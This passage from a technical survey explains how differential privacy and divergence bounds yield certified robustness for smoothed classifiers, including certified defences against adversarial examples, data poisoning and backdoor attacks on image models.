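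Bu and Zhang also analysed a simple case in which a straight boundary separates a tight cluster of examples from a more spread-out one. The most accurate boundary lies close to the tight cluster, where a small attack can push many examples across it. In ordinary training, the spread-out class has larger gradients and keeps the boundary there. Clipping makes the two classes' influence more equal and can move the boundary away from the tight cluster. They proved that if clipping moves it this way, the result is the most robust linear classifier for some attack size.

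The benefit in this analysis comes from clipping, not the noise. In experiments with clipping but no noise, which gives no privacy, networks could also be at least as robust as ordinary ones. The training settings mattered more than the value of $\varepsilon$. These results don't show that privacy itself produces robustness, but they are good evidence that the two need not conflict.

More recent work hasn't settled whether training with DP-SGD makes networks less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) still says that networks trained this way tend to be less robust, while *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites studies on both sides.

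### What robust training does to privacy

Defences against adversarial examples can reveal which examples a network was trained on. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Song and colleagues tested six such defences, and all six made it easier to work out whether a particular example had been in the training set. Many of these defences train the network to give a stable answer in a region around each training image, and that stability can reveal that the image was used in training. But Tursynbek and colleagues cite a proof by Hayes that training on adversarial examples can make training examples either easier or harder to identify, depending on the size of the adversarial attack and the number of training examples.

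*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* found a related conflict in defences against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training images from a network. It showed that several recent defences work by making the network rely on fragile patterns, which help it classify images but can be disrupted by a small change. These defences therefore gain privacy by giving up robustness. They don't use differential privacy, so we can't infer from this result whether DP-SGD works in the same way.

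### Both guarantees in one network

A network can have both a privacy guarantee and a robustness certificate if its designers supply a proof for each. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) describes StoBatch, a system that uses Laplace noise for both. For privacy, StoBatch draws noise for the training images and a hidden layer once and reuses the noisy values, because fresh draws would reveal more about the originals. For the certificate, it draws new noise many times at prediction.

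If the noise in the image covers attacks of size $\kappa$ and the noise in the hidden layer covers attacks of size $\varphi$, their combined certificate covers

$$\frac{\kappa\varphi}{\kappa + \varphi}.$$

The formula for this combination gives a smaller size than either $\kappa$ or $\varphi$, although Phan and colleagues present the combination as an advantage over methods that add noise in only one place. The size is smaller because they multiply the scores from two separately randomised runs, and the privacy rule for two releases adds their values of $\varepsilon$. Multiplying the scores also widens the winner's lead, which allows a larger $\varepsilon$. When both kinds of noise give the same scores and cover the same attack size, the two effects cancel, and the combined certificate is the same size as one from either noise alone.

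*Augment then Smooth* uses a simpler design that keeps the two kinds of noise separate. It trains with DP-SGD on several noisy copies of each image and averages their gradients before clipping. Together, the copies have no more influence than a single image, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee. At prediction it applies the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues. This doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because the weights are already private and using them is post-processing.

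With $\varepsilon = 3$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and smoothing noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25 was:

| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |

DP-SGD alone did better than ordinary training on MNIST and worse on the other two datasets. Adding noisy copies made a much larger difference on all three, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered ordinary accuracy by only about 2 points. The method also certified more CIFAR-10 images than StoBatch and two other systems that offer both guarantees. The comparison doesn't include a non-private network trained on noisy copies, so it doesn't show how much the privacy guarantee lowers certified accuracy.

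## Where are privacy and divergence certificates still used?

For a single layer of Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a larger radius than PixelDP or the Rényi bound and is just as easy to compute. However, the Neyman–Pearson argument behind it requires sorting every possible noisy input by its density ratio. This is simple when the ratio depends on one coordinate, but the ratio can be too complicated to work out when a classifier adds noise in several steps or when the noise is in the training data.

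Privacy and divergence bounds need less information than the tight Gaussian bound, so researchers still use them for classifiers with several noisy steps, for other kinds of noise and attack, and for attacks on training data. We can bound each part of a system separately and then combine the bounds. Any upper limit on the divergence gives a correct certificate, although a loose limit gives a smaller one.

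### Several noisy steps

A classifier might look at a noisy image, decide which part matters, and then look at that part again with less noise. Post-processing alone doesn't cover this, because the second look uses the original image again. Lyu and colleagues covered it with the composition rule for Gaussian noise. If step $i$ adds noise $\sigma_i$, an attack of size $r$ has $\mu_i = r/\sigma_i$ in that step, and all the steps together have

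$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \dots + \mu_k^2}.$$

This holds even if each step depends on the results of the earlier ones. In the worst case, the privacy loss in step $i$ is Gaussian with variance $\mu_i^2$, whatever the earlier steps returned. The total loss is then a sum of independent Gaussians, so the variances add.

The whole procedure is therefore as private as a single step whose noise $\sigma$ satisfies

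$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

Theorem 2.3 of Lyu and colleagues puts this $\sigma$ into Cohen and colleagues' formula.

For example, two steps with noise 0.354 each are equivalent to one step with $\sigma = 0.25$. If the final label has $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the certified radius is $2.326 \times 0.25 \approx 0.58$, the same as for ordinary smoothing. An attack of that size has $\mu = 1.645$ in each step, and the two values combine to 2.326. Adding them would also give a correct certificate, but with a radius of only 0.41.

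A classifier that doesn't adapt could average the two noisy copies of the image, and the average would also have noise of 0.25. Adapting the second step to the first therefore doesn't reduce the certified radius. Some earlier methods chose a noise level for each image but left that choice out of the proof, so their certificates weren't valid.

### Masking irrelevant pixels

Lyu and colleagues used the second step to defend against L-infinity attacks. On an image with $d$ pixel values, an attack of size $t$ can change the image by an L2 distance of up to $t\sqrt{d}$, so larger images need more noise. Removing irrelevant parts of the image reduces this distance.

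In this system, a small network first predicts a mask from a noisy copy of the image, giving each pixel value a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise. An L-infinity attack can move the masked image by at most $t\|w\|_2$ instead of $t\sqrt{d}$, so the second step can use proportionally less noise without weakening the guarantee. The base classifier receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

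Suppose the equivalent single-step noise is 0.5, divided equally between the steps, and the mask keeps a quarter of the pixel values. The noise is 0.707 in the first step and 0.354 in the second. The pixels that the mask keeps have noise of about 0.32 in the weighted average, compared with 0.5 in ordinary smoothing. The certified radius is the same for a given $p_A$, but the clearer image should raise $p_A$.

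Masking doesn't help against L2 attacks, because the attacker can put the whole change on the pixels that the mask keeps.

To test the mask, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy on unaltered images was:

| Width of whole image (pixels) | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|
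| 32 (no background) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| 48 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 50.4% |
| 96 | 33.8% | 36.9% | 56.3% |

At a width of 96, the adaptive mask was 15 percentage points ahead of the best alternative, which learned the shape of the noise during training. These figures come from 200 test images. The level of protection also differs between rows, because the L-infinity radius for a given $p_A$ is a third as large at width 96 as at width 32.

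The second test asked whether a person's mouth was slightly open in celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. Random cropping changed the mouth's position, so no fixed mask could work well. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the adaptive mask raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% at an L-infinity radius of 0.004, about one step on the 0–255 pixel scale.

The gains on unmodified ImageNet photographs were much smaller. With $\sigma = 1$, certified accuracy at radius 0.005 rose from 21.7% to 23.1%. The largest gain was 1.6 percentage points, at radius 0.001 with $\sigma = 0.5$, but that radius is a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

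The composition rule is exact for Gaussian noise, so this method loses no tightness. An attack that changes every pixel value by the full allowed amount reaches the limit in both steps. Other kinds of noise generally have no such simple rule, so the combined guarantee has to be computed numerically.

### Certification as an optimisation problem

Li and colleagues derived their formula by hand for one family of divergences. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* turned the same idea into a general calculation. An f-divergence has the form

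$$D_f(P \| Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[f\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Different choices of $f$ give total variation, Kullback–Leibler, hockey-stick and many other divergences.

The first task is to find an upper limit $\tau_i$ on each chosen divergence between the noise around an attacked image and the noise around the original. By the data-processing inequality, the label probabilities must obey the same limits. Write $p = (p_A, p_B, p_C)$ for the original probabilities of A, B and all other labels combined, and $q$ for the probabilities after the attack. The calculation is then

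$$\min_q\; (q_A - q_B) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_A + q_B + q_C = 1, \quad D_{f_i}(q \| p) \le \tau_i \text{ for every } i.$$

If the minimum is positive, no allowed attack can put B ahead of A. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and a standard solver can find it.

With more than two labels, several divergences together can certify a larger radius than any one of them alone. Suppose label A has probability 40% and label B has 10%. Total variation certifies $0.378\sigma$, Rényi divergence of order 2 certifies $0.446\sigma$, and the two together certify $0.456\sigma$. The combined radius is larger because the tie between A and B that limits the Rényi bound requires moving more probability than the total variation bound allows. Exact hockey-stick divergences at two well-chosen thresholds reach the tight radius of $0.514\sigma$, while other divergences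 generally fall short of it.

A second version uses the full distribution of the network's scores. Suppose that on 60% of noisy copies the network gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and on the other 40% it gives A 0.45 and B 0.55. Counting votes gives $p_A = 0.6$ and a tight radius of $0.25\sigma$. Averaging the scores gives 0.78 and a radius of $0.77\sigma$. But A leads by 1 on the first group and trails by only 0.1 on the second, so it keeps the higher average until the first group shrinks from 60% to about 9%. With Gaussian noise, no perturbation smaller than $1.59\sigma$ can shrink the group that far, so the full distribution gives a radius of $1.59\sigma$.

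The framework works with any noise distribution whose divergences can be bounded. In experiments on several image tasks and one audio task, it improved on earlier methods in either certified robustness or computing time.

### Attacks in other norms

Hayes compared divergences for Gaussian noise and also used Kullback–Leibler divergence to certify against attacks measured in other norms. For an Lp attack with whole-number $p$, the noise $z$ added to each pixel value has a density proportional to $e^{-|z/\sigma|^p}$. This is Laplace noise for $p = 1$ and Gaussian noise for $p = 2$, and it approaches uniform noise as $p$ grows.

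Hayes's expression for the divergence between two such distributions is exact only when $p$ is even. When $p$ is odd it is too large, which makes the certificates smaller than necessary but still correct. For Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$, Hayes uses $L/\lambda$, while the exact value for a change of $L$ to one pixel value is

$$\frac{L}{\lambda} + e^{-L/\lambda} - 1.$$

In the running example, Hayes's expression certifies an L1 radius of $1.61\lambda$, while the exact expression certifies $2.54\lambda$. PixelDP certifies $2.30\lambda$, and the tight bound is $3.91\lambda$.

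With $\sigma = 0.25$, Hayes certified some CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images against L3, L4 and L5 attacks. But the radius shrinks towards zero as $p$ increases, because the divergence also contains terms for smaller norms, and their coefficients grow with $p$. Using a very large $p$ therefore can't give a useful L-infinity certificate. Lyu and colleagues cite several proofs that, for a large family of noise distributions, the L-infinity radius must shrink with the square root of the number of pixel values.

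### Attacks on training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a network's training examples. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also alter the test image, for example by adding a pattern that the poisoned network has learned to associate with a wrong label.

AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains that smoothing theory applies to any function, not just classifiers. We can therefore treat training a network and classifying one image as a single function of the training set and that image. Smoothing this function means training many networks on randomised versions of the data and counting their votes.

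*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* applies the optimisation method to this problem. Its randomisation has three parts:

- Draw a random bag of $k$ training examples, with replacement.
- Add noise to each image in the bag, and optionally replace some labels at random.
- Add noise to the test image if the attacker might have altered it.

The attacker has four separate limits: the number of training examples altered, the change to each of those images, the change to their labels, and the change to the test image. The attacker can replace examples but can't add or remove any.

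The Neyman–Pearson argument is impractical here because the density of the randomised data is an average over all possible ordered bags. With 60,000 training examples and bags of 100, there are about $10^{478}$ such bags.

The framework avoids this average by pairing each bag from the clean training set with the bag that has the same positions in the poisoned set. The divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence between the paired bags. For a given attack, the divergence between two paired bags depends only on how many poisoned examples the pair contains, so about $10^{478}$ terms reduce to 101.

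Suppose the attacker alters $m$ of the $n$ training examples, moving each image by an L2 distance of at most $r$, and moves the test image by at most $r_{\text{test}}$. With Gaussian noise, the limit for any f-divergence is

$$\tau_f = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr[s \text{ poisoned examples in the bag}]\; \delta_f\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,r^2 + r_{\text{test}}^2}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\delta_f(u)$ is the divergence between two Gaussians that are $u$ standard deviations apart. The probabilities come from a binomial distribution with $k$ draws and a chance of $m/n$ on each. To use a different noise distribution, one replaces $\delta_f$ and the distance inside it. To use a different sampling rule, one replaces the probabilities. The optimisation problem stays the same, so nobody has to derive a new certificate for every combination.

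For example, take $n = 60{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and suppose the attacker moves 600 training images by a distance of 1 each without changing the labels or the test image. A bag contains no poisoned image with probability 37%, one with probability 37%, and more than one otherwise. The total variation limit is 0.482, so with two labels, A is safe if it gets more than 98.2% of the votes. A hockey-stick divergence with a threshold of about 2.5 lowers the requirement to 96.2%.

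This certificate needs both bagging and noise. Without noise, a single poisoned image might completely change a network's vote, and 63% of the bags contain at least one such image. If noise were used without bagging, the 600 changes would amount to an L2 distance of 24.5, or 49 standard deviations, which is too large to certify with any realistic number of votes.

### What the framework certified

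The experiments used 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The baseline for backdoor attacks was RAB, an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to the entire training set without drawing bags. In one test, which used only the digits 1 and 7, the attacker could move each poisoned image and the test image by an L2 distance of 1. RAB certified almost nothing once the attacker could poison 0.5% of the training images, while the new framework still had a certified accuracy above 45% at 2%.

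Adding noise to the images helps only if the attacker's changes are small. On MNIST, the certificates were much larger than those from bagging alone when each image could change by 1, but almost the same when it could change by 2. Covering larger changes requires more noise, which makes the images harder to learn from. Randomizing the labels harmed learning even more. When the attacker could change labels too, the framework beat plain bagging only on tasks with two classes.

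The pairing step loses some tightness. The average over paired bags equals the divergence for an observer who sees the noisy data and is also told which positions are in the bag. The certificate must therefore hold even for a base classifier that uses this information, although ordinary training doesn't. In pure bagging with distinct examples, the bag's contents already reveal the positions, so pairing loses no tightness. With noise, the true guarantee may be larger than the certified one. The same is true of BagFlip, an earlier method whose certificates the new framework reproduces exactly.

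### Noise in a shared model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already used a divergence to certify against backdoors in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. In each round, the server clips the model's parameters to a maximum norm $\rho$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and combines their predictions by vote.

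Their proof assumes that the attackers act together in a single round. It first bounds how far the poisoned updates can move the parameters, which gives a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the poisoned model and the clean one. Every later round treats both models in the same way, so the data-processing inequality applies. The clipping and noise allow a stronger form of it, which multiplies the limit by

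$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

in each round. With $\rho = \sigma$, ten clean rounds reduce the limit to about 2% of its original value.

The label cannot change if the final divergence is below $-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)$. This is the order-1 case of Li and colleagues' bound, so the method is loose in the same way as the Rényi certificate, and its analysis of training may add further looseness.

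The proof also requires a convex training objective, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on handwritten characters and loan records. More clients and fewer attackers gave larger certificates. Extra training rounds didn't increase the largest certified radius, because the factor above was too close to 1 to have an effect.

### Private training as a defence against poisoning

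Private training limits the influence of each training example, so it also limits poisoning. According to Dvijotham and colleagues, who developed the f-divergence framework, Ma and colleagues used this limit in 2019 to certify accuracy over a whole test set, and Liu and colleagues extended the approach to individual predictions in 2023.

The simplest certificate uses group privacy. Suppose training satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, and a freshly trained network returns label A with probability 0.99 on some test image. If an attacker adds or removes $R$ training examples, the probability of any other label rises to at most $0.01\,e^{R\varepsilon}$. This bound stays below one half for $R < 3.91/\varepsilon$, which allows up to 39 examples at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but only one at $\varepsilon = 3$.

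*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out that Liu and colleagues' analysis is wrong because it ignores that sensitivity grows with the number of altered examples. The paper replaces group privacy with the full privacy curve of DP-SGD. It finds the worst-case distribution of the privacy loss for each training step, then convolves these distributions numerically to get the distribution of the summed loss. Noise in the test image adds one more term to the sum, which gives a certificate against backdoor attacks.

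The method also considers different attacks separately. For 100 changes to the training set, it certifies 101 cases, from 100 additions and no removals to no additions and 100 removals. A single privacy curve for all of them would have to combine the worst values from different attacks, even if no single attack reached them all. Apart from small numerical errors in the safe direction, treating the cases separately gives a certificate for DP-SGD that is tight when nothing else is known about the network. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method certified more than Liu and colleagues' approach.

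Estimating $p_A$ for DP-SGD requires training many networks. A cheaper option, called Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training set into $N$ separate parts and trains one network on each. If each of the attacker's $R$ changes affects only one part, and the noise in the test image has privacy curve $\delta_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon)$, the combined curve is

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon).$$

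With 100 parts, 10 changes and a test-image attack of size $0.5\sigma$, this gives $\delta = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.197 \approx 0.28$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. A label with more than 78% of the probability therefore keeps its majority. The same 100 networks can be used for every test image.
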